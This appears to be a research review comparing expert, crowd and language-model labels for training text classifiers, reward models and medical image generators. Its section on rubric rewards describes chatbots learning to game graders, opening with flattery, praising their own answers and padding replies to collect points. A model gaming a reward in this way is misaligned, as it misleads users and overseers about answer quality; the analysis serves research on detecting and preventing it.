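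1. A language model with no training on the task reads a definition of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, and the model misses many of them.
2. A clustering program groups the ads labelled clickbait by similarity, and separately groups those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
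3. Within each overlap, the program finds pairs of ads that are nearly alike but have opposite labels. If there are too many for the experts to review, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the pool.
4. Experts label the pairs. A random split sends some of their labels to training and keeps the others for testing.
5. Developers retrain the model on the training labels and repeat the process. They stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

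Krause and Chang tested the loop on two ad-safety tasks, using two versions of Google's Gemini Nano with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. As a baseline, they trained each model on about 100,000 crowd labels per task. With expert labels, they used roughly 250 examples for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the easier one. The scores below measure each model's agreement with the experts, using Cohen's kappa.

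| Task | Model size | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model's kappa rose by 55–65%. The smaller model's kappa barely rose, but it matched its baseline with a tiny fraction of the data. No model came close to the level of agreement between experts. Going from 100,000 labels to 250 is a 400-fold reduction. The 10,000-fold reduction in the paper's title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

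They also report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with one another (kappa) is above 0.8. This threshold is a rule of thumb from Google's own work, and the experiment did not test it because it did not vary the quality of the expert labels. On the harder task, the experts' kappa was slightly lower, at 0.78, and the larger model still improved by 65%.

### What produced the improvement

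The expert-trained and crowd-trained models differed in more than who labelled their data. The experts labelled difficult pairs, and about 40% of their set were violations. The crowd's set was mostly ordinary benign ads, with about 5% violations. The expert-trained models also went through five or six rounds of selection and retraining. Krause and Chang report no results for experts labelling a random sample or for models trained on crowd labels of the difficult pairs, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from expertise.

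A rough calculation suggests that accuracy alone explains little of the saving. On the curated items, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one. If everyone's errors were independent and equally likely in both classes, each expert would have been right about 95% of the time, and the crowd about 84% of the time on the easier task and 74% on the harder one. Under the formula for random noise, one expert label would then be worth about two crowd labels on the easier task and between three and four on the harder one, far fewer than 400.

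Crowd workers may have made the same mistakes repeatedly, which extra labels cannot average out. The selection of difficult items may also explain much of the result. Or the baseline may have been much larger than necessary, since classifiers often learn most of what they can from the first few hundred or thousand labels. Krause and Chang do not show how well the models did with, say, 5,000 crowd labels.

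The test also favoured the expert-trained models, because its items were selected by the same process as their training data and so resembled it. The crowd-trained models were trained mostly on ordinary ads.

The kappas also depend on the 40% share of violations in the test. A classifier that was right on 78.5% of each class would have a kappa of 0.56 on such a test. If violations made up 1% of the items and its error rates stayed the same, its kappa would be about 0.05. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, because ordinary ads are easier to classify than the curated ones. Still, a high score on the difficult items doesn't show how the classifier performs on live traffic.

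### Crowd labels against model labels

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) separately varied the source of the labels, the way items were selected and the quantity. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. The difficulty is distinguishing hostility to a group from criticism of immigration policy.

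Cleaning left 277,902 comments, from which the language model Llama 3.3 picked out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowd workers then labelled 5,000 of these. At least three workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority labels became the reference standard. One worker labelled each of the other 3,800, which became training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 separately labelled the whole pool.

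The workers and the models answered the same two questions. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy? If so, does it portray these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems? A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. In an earlier pilot, ten workers had answered just one question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175.

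The seven training conditions were:

- up to 530 comments chosen by active learning, with human labels or with model labels
- up to 530 comments chosen at random, with human labels or with model labels
- all 3,800 training comments, with human labels or with model labels
- 24,774 comments with model labels

The researchers trained four encoders, small language models suited to classification, under each condition, using ten random seeds for each. The table gives average macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments. The active-learning row shows the version that chose the comments the classifier was least certain about.

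| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, active learning | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
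| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | Local hardware | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With 3,800 labels each, GPT-5.2's labels and the crowd's produced almost equally good classifiers on three encoders, and GPT-5.2's produced a better one on ModernGBERT. On the other encoders, most of GPT-5.2's advantage came from having more labels. It labelled the whole pool for about a tenth of what the crowd labels cost, and the resulting classifiers beat the human-supervised ones on three of the four encoders. On german-bert, the extra labels made the classifier worse. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers scored the classifiers against estimated probabilities instead of majority labels, including probabilities from the Dawid–Skene model.

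Hakimi and colleagues attribute the cost advantage to the two-question form. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the pool hostile with the single question and 21.8% with the two-question form, compared with 21.7% in the human reference standard. With the single question, it tended to flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. Its flagging rate for comments about welfare and economic competition was 28.7 percentage points higher than the human rate, and the two-question form reduced that gap to 0.7 points.

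In the trained classifiers, the form mattered mainly when labels were few. With 3,800 labels, the two-question form raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050. With the full set, the larger number of labels made up for most of the difference, and the two forms came within 0.021 of each other. Even if the single-question form had trailed by 0.021 on every encoder, it would still have slightly beaten the 3,800 human labels on the three encoders where GPT-5.2's labels outperformed them. So the claim that only the two-question form makes model labelling worthwhile is too strong.

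The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Confidence was above 90% for 2–14% of the human-supervised classifiers' errors, compared with 11–30% for classifiers trained on the full GPT-5.2 set and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen's labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

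FutureSearch, a company that sells automated labelling, also found no loss of accuracy from using a model's labels in a small test. In its *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning*, a language model sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories such as "album" and "village". Classifiers trained on 200 of its labels were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for those trained on human labels. The model's labels matched the human ones 96.1% of the time, and the categories were easy to tell apart, so the result is weak evidence about policy or medical judgments.

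### How far the TikTok study speaks to expert labelling

No specialist supplied training labels in the TikTok study, but a domain expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 test comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of these comments (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with one another was 0.47. These results suggest that the majority label was a reasonable standard for the task. But each human training label came from a single worker, so GPT-5.2 was compared with labels noisier than the majority labels in the test.

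The test also could not have shown the full benefit of expert training labels. If an expert and the crowd disagreed about a sarcastic comment and the expert was right, a classifier that had learned from the expert would be marked wrong. A fair comparison would need experts to label the training set and a separate panel of experts to decide the test labels.

Specialists also had less room to improve on the crowd in this task, because German speakers can often recognise hostility without professional training. Some comments, however, were hard to judge without political knowledge or the video, which the labellers could not see. The TikTok result therefore applies best to judgments that a careful layperson could make with clear instructions.

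### Choosing which items to label

Active learning made little difference in the TikTok study. Each run began with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the next batch: two picked comments on which the classifier was uncertain, one picked varied comments, and one combined both criteria. None reliably beat random selection. The simplest uncertainty method had the highest average score over the ten rounds in 11 of 12 combinations of encoder and label source, but its lead was only about 0.01.

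The effect was clearer in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of coordination failures between people and AI controllers. A simple classifier learned to attribute each failure from a recorded trace of events. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 after 300 labels when the researchers chose the most uncertain traces for labelling, and after 400 when they chose traces at random. The two methods then converged near 0.66, so active learning needed a quarter fewer labels to reach 0.65 but did not produce a better final classifier.

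Both savings are tiny compared with Google's, but the studies selected from different kinds of data. Google selected from traffic in which fewer than 1% of ads were violations. A random sample of 500 ads would have contained at most about five violations, so almost any method that found more would have helped. In the TikTok study, Llama had already removed the irrelevant comments, and the researchers had deliberately included more of the comments that GPT-5.2 had classified as hostile, so there was less for active learning to find. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in an unfiltered pool.

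In Google's comparison, the selected items also had better labels, while the TikTok study used the same source of labels for active and random selection. The TikTok study's crowd workers agreed more closely with the expert than Google's crowd workers did, so expert labels would have corrected fewer mistakes there. The two results are compatible, because selection helps most when the class is rare and nobody has filtered the pool, and expert labels help most when cheaper labellers are often wrong.

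### Sending experts the items that models dispute

Developers can also have several models label everything and ask experts only about the items on which the models disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, six language models from different companies used an early codebook to label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. The researchers measured disagreement on each utterance as

D = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ n

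where n is the number of models and p(c) is the share of them that chose label c. The score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. A five-to-one split scores 0.25, an even split between two labels 0.39, and an even split between three labels 0.61. The experts therefore saw more of the cases where the models' answers scattered across several labels than of those where one model differed from the rest.

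Language models labelled a test set using a codebook revised from the experts' answers. The researchers compared these labels with ones that experts had agreed on during six months of weekly meetings. With the revised codebook those meetings produced, the models matched the experts' labels 57.8% of the time. When experts instead labelled disputed utterances and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the early codebook accordingly, accuracy rose to 64.9%. When the experts answered general questions about the disputes without seeing the transcripts, accuracy reached at most 60.5%.

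The reasons behind the labels seem to have helped the model that rewrote the codebook. Two automatic methods for improving the instructions without expert labels did worse than leaving the early codebook unchanged. Disagreement among other models about a boundary does not show which side the experts would choose.

The researchers describe this as cutting months of revision to days. However, the experts already knew the task, and the few hours they spent giving feedback do not include the time they took to learn it. The six-month codebook may also have worked better for human labellers, whom the study did not test. Even with the best codebook, the models disagreed with the experts on more than a third of the utterances.

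*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the preferences used to train chatbots. A language model first chooses the better reply in every pair, and a reward model learns from those choices. The method then uses the distribution of the reward model's scores to find pairs that the language model probably labelled wrongly. People correct those labels, and the reward model is retrained. On two public datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries, Xu and colleagues matched the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. The original labels in both datasets came mostly from contractors, so the experiment shows that the method saves human effort but does not test specialist knowledge.

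Methods that rely on disagreement between models never send an expert the items on which all the models make the same mistake. In the TikTok data, for example, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 flagged between 45 and 63 percentage points more of the comments about border control than people did, whichever form of the question or reasoning setting the researchers used. The topic was too small to have much effect on the overall scores, but a review of disputed items could easily have missed the problem. To guard against this, developers can also send experts a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

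### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers can turn an automated grader's rubric marks into a reward, so that an expert's criteria guide training on replies the expert never sees. The simplest reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Suppose a user asks how to treat an infection with leftover antibiotics. A rubric might give five points for not recommending a dose, three for urging the user to see a clinician and two for listing signs that need urgent care. A reply that meets the first two criteria scores 0.8, and one that meets only the first scores 0.5.

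The training algorithm has the chatbot write several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If three replies earn rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.6, so the algorithm makes replies like the first more likely and replies like the other two less likely.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested training with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, guided by reference answers. Giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score worked better than adding up the criteria by formula. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version improved on training with a grader's plain numerical rating by up to about 30% in relative terms. On multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about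 7%.

The difference between those gains matters because HealthBench also uses an automated grader and rubrics, so a model trained to satisfy rubrics could score better there partly because it has learned to satisfy graders. Multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so they provide a more independent check, though they don't measure the quality of advice. The experiment also suggests that expert knowledge entered through the reference answers, since rubrics that a language model wrote without one produced weaker models than rubrics it wrote with one.

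### Satisfying the rubric without improving

A chatbot can earn a high reward without giving a good answer when the rubric or the grader misses something. Sometimes the problem is how the reward is calculated. In the antibiotics example, a reply that recommends a dose but also urges the user to see a clinician and lists the warning signs earns 0.5, the same as the incomplete but safer reply that gives no dose. Developers can avoid this by setting the reward to zero whenever a reply fails a critical criterion.

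Other gaps come from what the rubric leaves out. If no criterion covers length, a chatbot can collect points by mentioning every possible warning sign, which makes the important one hard to spot. If a criterion is that the reply "acknowledges uncertainty", a stock sentence may earn the point even when the reply then gives a confident wrong answer. An expert reading the whole reply would notice these problems, but the grader checks only the points that the expert thought to write down.

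Repeated sampling makes the grader's mistakes more damaging, so an error rate that would be acceptable in a one-off test can shape the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 10% of replies that fail an important criterion. If the chatbot writes eight replies to a prompt that all fail it, and the grader's mistakes are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one passes. That reply gets a higher reward than the others, so training makes similar replies more common.

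False alarms also distort training. A judge that raises them as often as the one in *TherapyGym* would penalise many good replies about self-harm. A chatbot trained with it might learn to avoid the subject or to answer every mention of sadness with a crisis number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reports that models learned during training to open with compliments to the user and end by praising their own answers. The researchers examined the high-scoring replies and added criteria that penalised these habits, but such criteria work only for tricks that someone has noticed.

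A more general safeguard is to have experts compare replies from before and after training without showing them the rubric or telling them which is which. If the rubric score keeps rising while the experts' preference for the newer replies levels off or falls, the chatbot is learning to score higher without giving better replies. The developers should then stop training or revise the rubric. This takes new expert labels throughout training, but far fewer than asking experts to judge every reply.

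### When an expert label is worth its price

Prices from the TikTok study give a rough idea of what Google could have afforded to pay its experts. At 8.3 cents each, 100,000 crowd labels would cost $8,300. For the easier task, experts labelled about 650 ads for training and testing. If two experts labelled each ad, $8,300 would pay about $6.40 per judgment. At $100 an hour, that buys nearly four minutes of an expert's time, which is plenty for judging an ad but not a long medical conversation.

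If the baseline used more crowd labels than it needed, and 10,000 would have trained an equally good model, the break-even price falls to 64 cents. GPT-5.2 labelled TikTok comments for about a tenth of a cent each, so 100,000 labels would cost about $110, or roughly 8 cents for each expert judgment they replaced. At these prices, a developer has little reason to pay specialists for training labels that a language model can supply equally well.

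Experts' greater accuracy does little to change this if the cheaper labellers' errors are random. An expert who is right 95% of the time provides as much information per label as about three labellers who are right 75% of the time, or about 20 who are right 60% of the time. Accuracy alone would justify paying $6.40 instead of 8.3 cents only if the crowd were right no more than about 55% of the time. For most tasks, buying more cheap labels would be better.

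The case for using experts is much stronger when cheaper labellers share a mistake, such as overlooking a drug interaction, because collecting more labels from them will not correct it. A few labels from a pharmacologist could reveal the problem, and a written rule based on those labels could correct thousands of others. The pharmacologist helps most by labelling items where such mistakes are likely and explaining the judgments so that others can apply them.

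Choosing carefully which examples to label also saves more money when labels are expensive. The 100 labels that active learning saved in *TRACE* would cost about $8 at the TikTok study's crowd rate, but $5,000 if each took a specialist half an hour at $100 an hour.

Developers still need trusted labels to check whether the cheap ones are good enough. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for evaluation even where models can supply the training data. Their own expert check shows that a first estimate takes little work. It covered 120 comments, and the 88.3% agreement between the expert and the crowd has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 480 comments. Measuring how often a classifier misses a rare and dangerous kind of reply would take many more, because the estimate's precision depends on how many dangerous replies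 the sample contains.

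## Training experiments with image models

The text experiments drew mostly on crowd workers, because many people can judge whether a comment is hostile. Experiments on medical images depend more on specialists, because the work involves tasks such as grading a photograph of a retina or recognising an immature blood cell, which few people can do. Some specialists label real images, which developers use to train classifiers that detect disease. Others judge artificial images, and developers use their judgments to train generators to produce more accurate images for research where real ones are scarce or private.

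### Adjudicated grades for a retinal classifier

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Its early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that are easy to miss or confuse with dust on the lens. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google compared ways of settling disagreements between graders and used adjudicated grades to develop a classifier.

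The classifier learned from about 1.67 million images with ordinary grades. Some grades came from a screening programme's grading centres, and others from ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. The classifier predicted the two kinds of grade separately, so it could learn from both without treating them as interchangeable.

Three retina specialists independently graded another 3,737 images, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed. The team used the agreed grades to tune the classifier, not to train it. They tried many versions and kept the settings, such as image resolution, architecture and learning rate, that produced the closest match to those grades.

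The same procedure produced the reference standard for a test on 1,813 gradable images from other patients, 210 of which showed moderate or worse disease. The table gives each grader's sensitivity and specificity for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Retina specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
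| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Classifier | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The retina specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 cases, grading 22 of them as showing no retinopathy. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the adjudicated grade. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of the differences, image artefacts 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages 16%.

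Discussion also exposed differences in how the specialists applied the rules. To detect swelling near the centre of the retina, some had been counting deposits within twice the distance the protocol allowed. By the end, the three had agreed on more precise definitions of the grades. Adjudication therefore helped partly by producing a better guideline, as when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their codebook.

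The specialists discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so any mistake that all three made stayed in the reference standard. Krause and colleagues also measured the specialists' sensitivity against this standard, which the specialists had set themselves. Both choices probably make the specialists look more accurate than they were.

The classifier caught more cases than any of the doctors, but it also wrongly flagged 123 of the 1,603 images without moderate or worse disease. The team had set a low threshold because screening should miss as few cases as possible. Across thresholds, the classifier performed about as well as an individual ophthalmologist or retina specialist.

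### How much adjudication contributed

Krause and colleagues conclude that a small set of adjudicated grades substantially improved the classifier. Their evidence is that it had a higher area under the curve than an earlier Google classifier for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Reference standard | Earlier classifier | Earlier classifier at higher resolution | Full new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
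| Majority of the retina specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The area under the curve, measured against the adjudicated grades, rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Raising the resolution from 299 to 779 pixels per side accounts for 0.018 of that 0.044 gain. The new classifier also had more training images and a newer architecture, and it was trained to predict five grades instead of a yes-or-no answer. Krause and colleagues did not report a version of it tuned on unadjudicated grades, so the effect of adjudication can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

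The adjudicated grades did help the team judge the effect of image resolution. At the lower resolution, a microaneurysm could take up a single pixel or less. When the team tested the classifier's detection of mild or worse disease, higher resolution seemed to add only about 0.01 to the area under the curve against the majority grades, but it raised the area from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. The majority had probably missed many of the same microaneurysms as the low-resolution classifier, so finding them did not improve the higher-resolution classifier's score against the majority grades.

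It was feasible to adjudicate 3,737 images, but not 1.67 million. When experts can label only a small share of the data carefully, using that share to choose between designs lets their labels influence the whole classifier. Krause and colleagues left for future work whether adjudicated grades would also make better training data.

### Experience and the quality of outlines

Some classifiers need to learn where a disease appears in an image, so experts have to outline it. In *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs*, Multusch, Hansen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to outline structures in 53 chest X-rays from intensive care. Five were medical students, five were radiology residents with one to four years of experience, and five were radiologists with more than five years. Three senior radiologists agreed on a reference outline for each structure.

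The researchers compared most outlines using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of one outline + area of the other)

The groups differed most on structures that are hard to see. For pneumonia, students averaged 0.52 and the senior group 0.63. Both groups' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.21. The readers knew that every patient had pneumonia, so the task was easier than finding and outlining it in an unselected set of X-rays.

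Years of experience explained little of the variation between readers. In a regression, more experience was associated with slightly better outlines of the lung and of a large vein near the heart, but had no significant effect on outlines of the heart, the pneumonia or an inserted catheter. The most experienced reader was only average on most structures. One resident ignored the instructions for outlining lungs and did far worse than the others. Checking each reader's early work would have caught this sooner than requiring more years of experience.

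Multusch and colleagues recommend assigning simple structures to less experienced readers and difficult ones to senior radiologists. This is plausible, but they did not train a model, so the study does not show how much worse a model would perform if its training labels had a Dice score of 0.52 instead of 0.63. They propose comparing models trained on many amateur outlines, a few expert outlines, and a mixture. This would help with budgeting, but it would vary the number of labels along with their quality. To isolate the effect of quality, researchers would have to train the same network on the same images twice, changing only the labels.

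### Teaching a generator with a pathologist's marks

Expert labels can also change what an image generator produces. A diffusion model, the most common kind of generator in this work, learns to remove noise from images, then makes new ones by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A model trained on a small medical dataset may produce cells that look realistic to a layperson but have the wrong colour or nucleus shape.

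Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, corrected such faults by adapting the reward-model method from chatbot training:

1. They trained a diffusion model on 2,048 real images of bone-marrow cells, 128 for each of 16 cell types. Given a cell type, the model produces a new image of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. The model produced 3,936 artificial images. A pathologist marked an image implausible if it broke any of seven criteria: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the ratio of nucleus to cytoplasm, the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the chromatin pattern, inclusions, and granules.
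3. A reward model learned to predict these marks from the image and its intended cell type.
4. The researchers retrained the generator, giving more weight to artificial images that the reward model scored as plausible.

To save time, the pathologist gave each image one overall mark and did not record which criteria it broke. The researchers supplemented these marks with real images to which they had assigned cell types at random. When the assigned type was wrong, they labelled the pair implausible, which taught the reward model to recognise mismatches at no cost in expert time. The reward model's loss was the sum of its squared errors:

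reward loss = Σ (y − Γ)² over artificial images + λ × Σ (y − Γ)² over real images

Here y is 1 for a plausible image and 0 for an implausible one, Γ is the predicted plausibility, and λ sets the influence of the real images. (The paper codes implausible images as 1, but the next step works only if a high Γ means plausible.)

The loss for retraining the generator has two parts:

generator loss = average of [−Γ × log p] over artificial images + β × average of [−log p] over real images

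Here p is the probability that the generator assigns to an image, given its cell type. Lowering −log p makes the generator more likely to produce similar images. An artificial image with a predicted plausibility of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with 0.1. The real images limit the generator's drift, as the distance penalty does in chatbot training, and β sets the strength of that limit.

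This loss mostly ignores implausible images, although Sun and colleagues describe it as penalising them. Because Γ is a weight between 0 and 1, an implausible image has little influence, and nothing in the formula directly pushes the generator away from it. The method is close to training the generator on the best of its own images.

### What the pathologist's marks improved

A pathologist judged 400 images from the generator before retraining and 400 after. The share of plausible images rose from 21% to 75%. Among white blood cells, the share for basophils rose from 16% to 100%, but only 40% of monocyte images were plausible after retraining. Each set had only 25 images of each cell type, so the figures for individual types are rough.

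Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise the 16 cell types using only artificial images, then tested them on 512 real ones. For comparison, they trained a generator with automatic feedback from a model that checked whether each image looked like the intended cell type.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 on real images |
|---|---|
| Artificial, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Artificial, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
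| Artificial, pathologist's marks only | 71.8 |
| Artificial, pathologist's marks and mismatched real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

The full method closed about 83% of the gap between untuned artificial images and real ones, while automatic feedback closed 17%. Using only 10% of the pathologist's marks, about 390, still produced a clear improvement. The retrained generator's images also covered more of the variety in the real images, although the pathologist had not judged variety.

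The comparison slightly overstates what the pathologist added. Training used a different technique for the automatic feedback, so the type of feedback was not the only difference. The mismatched real images also contributed 4 points without any new expert labels. But the pathologist's marks alone raised F1 by 11.5 points, far more than the automatic check did.

No classifier trained on artificial images outperformed the one trained on real images. Sun and colleagues did not test whether adding artificial images to the real ones helped, so their results mainly support using artificial images where researchers cannot share patients' data.

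In another experiment, a pathologist divided neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell, into two subtypes that the original dataset had combined. A high share of the less mature subtype can indicate an acute infection. After further training with these labels, the generator could produce either subtype on request.

### The risk of relying on one expert

A generator trained on one pathologist's marks also learns that pathologist's mistakes and preferences. If the pathologist wrongly rejects unusual but healthy cells, the generator will produce fewer of them, and a classifier trained on its images may fail to recognise them.

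The standard for plausibility seems to have changed during the study. When the training labels were collected, 38% of the untuned generator's images were judged plausible, but in the later evaluation only 21% were. The difference is too large to be chance, and the mix of cell types was nearly the same, so either the pathologist had become stricter or a different pathologist applied a stricter standard. The improvement to 75% is much larger than this shift, but a smaller improvement might not have been real.

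The evaluation also repeated the judgment used in training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator played the same role as the reward model, so the high plausibility rate shows that the generator learned the pathologist's preferences. The classifier test provides evidence that those preferences were sound, because blood specialists had separately agreed on the labels for the real test images.

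Two pathologists could have judged the same 400 images, in mixed order and without knowing which generator made each one. This would have taken little extra work and shown how much of the improvement depended on one person's threshold.

### From expert labels to expert checklists

Three later projects gave experts different roles. In *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dermatologist wrote checklists and a language model that can read images applied them. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) used what it describes as AI-generated checklists and a reward that needed no expert labels. *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2025), a computer-vision workshop paper, returned to direct scores from radiologists. In all three projects, researchers added the artificial images to real ones when training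 a classifier.

| Project | What trained the generator | Experts' judgment of the final images | Classifier without feedback | Classifier with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's marks on a dermatologist's checklists | 55.5% met at least three of five criteria, up from 18.5% | 31.5% accuracy | 38.3% accuracy |
| Chung and colleagues | Scores from a medical image-and-text model | Ranked first in 67% of 100 chest X-ray cases | 56.6% accuracy on chest X-rays | 57.0% accuracy on chest X-rays |
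| Prakash and colleagues | Four radiologists' quality scores | None reported | F1 of 0.146 | F1 of 0.118 |

Wang and colleagues worked with 20 skin conditions. Their generator takes a real photograph of one condition, adds some noise, and then removes it so that the same part of the body shows a different condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marks whether the result meets five criteria: location, type of lesion, shape and size, colour, and texture. For melanoma, the checklist describes an asymmetric patch with irregular borders and several shades of colour.

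The generator makes images in pairs, and the image that meets more criteria wins. If neither meets more than two, both lose, and if they tie on three or more, both win. Only 397 of 1,024 pairs produced a single winner. The best results came from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the generator on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its basic loss for a pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(p(winner) / p₀(winner)) − log(p(loser) / p₀(loser))])

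Here p is the probability of an image under the current generator and p₀ is its probability under the starting generator. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, with β × log(p/p₀) replacing the reward score. Unlike the weighted loss in the bone-marrow study, it makes the losing image less likely as well as making the winning one more likely. Wang and colleagues apply it to the individual steps of noise removal.

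Accuracy rose from 29.3% with real images alone to 38.3% when artificial images generated with feedback were added. Artificial images from the same generator without feedback raised it to 31.5%, so the feedback added about 7 of the 9 percentage points. With a stronger classifier network, DINOv2, accuracy was 50.7% without feedback and 55.0% with it. When only 310 real images were available, the feedback raised DINOv2's accuracy from 30.1% to 37.4%, still well below the 49.9% it reached with all 3,100 real images and no artificial ones.

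The medical experts judged the final images using the same checklists that had guided the training. Their ratings show that the generator learned to meet the criteria as people understood them, not just as GPT-4o applied them. The ratings do not show whether meeting the criteria is enough to make an image medically accurate. The experts found that 44.5% of the final images still failed at least three of the five criteria.

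### The effect of a more detailed checklist

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closest to varying only the quality of expert input. They trained the generator once with a single-sentence description of each condition and once with the full five-part checklists, keeping the grader and training method the same.

The short descriptions raised the smaller classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, only 1.4 points above the result without feedback, while the detailed checklists raised it to 38.3%. GPT-4o's judgements of the images therefore helped little until a dermatologist had specified what to look for. The stronger classifier showed a similar difference, but all four of its scores for the short descriptions are identical to those the paper reports for a different training method with the full checklists. One set may be a copying error, so the smaller classifier's results are safer evidence.

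The experiment varied the instructions but not the accuracy of individual labels. Five separate criteria give the grader more ways to distinguish between two images, which might help even if the medical content were no better. Comparing the dermatologist's checklist with an equally long one written by a layperson would separate the effect of the medical content from the effect of having more criteria.

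### A reward without new expert labels

Chung and colleagues extended the approach to skin photographs, chest X-rays, breast tissue and retinas. A language model writes a description of each training image and a checklist for each disease. A separate medical model, MedSigLIP, which places images and text in a common numerical space, then gives each artificial image four scores:

- its similarity to the written description
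- its similarity to the disease checklist
- the log-probability that a simple classifier assigns to the correct diagnosis
- its similarity to the real image that the description came from

The training loss combines the usual noise-removal error with the average of these scores:

loss = 0.2 × noise-removal error − 0.8 × average score

Each score is a smooth function of the image's pixels, so the training program can calculate how to change the generator to raise the score. Training therefore doesn't require pairs of images or a reward model trained on new expert marks.

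Experts may still have shaped the skin experiment indirectly. Much of its checklist matches the wording of the one a dermatologist designed for *Doctor Approved*, and the two papers share one author. The skin results are therefore weak evidence that a language model can write the criteria without an expert.

The gains for classifiers were mostly small. Compared with the best generator trained without a reward, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points on skin photographs, 0.4 on chest X-rays and 1.0 on retinas. The X-ray and retina test sets were so small that each of those gains amounts to about two images. Accuracy rose more on breast tissue, from 79.5% to 83.8%.

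Two physicians ranked artificial chest X-rays without knowing which method had made them, and placed the *CRAFT* image first in 67% of cases. This supports the method over its competitors, but a ranking does not show whether even the best image would pass as a real case. On Chung and colleagues' own automated measure, 61% of their artificial X-rays fell below the threshold they set, compared with a quarter of real ones, which suggests that many would not pass. No physicians judged the skin, breast or retinal images.

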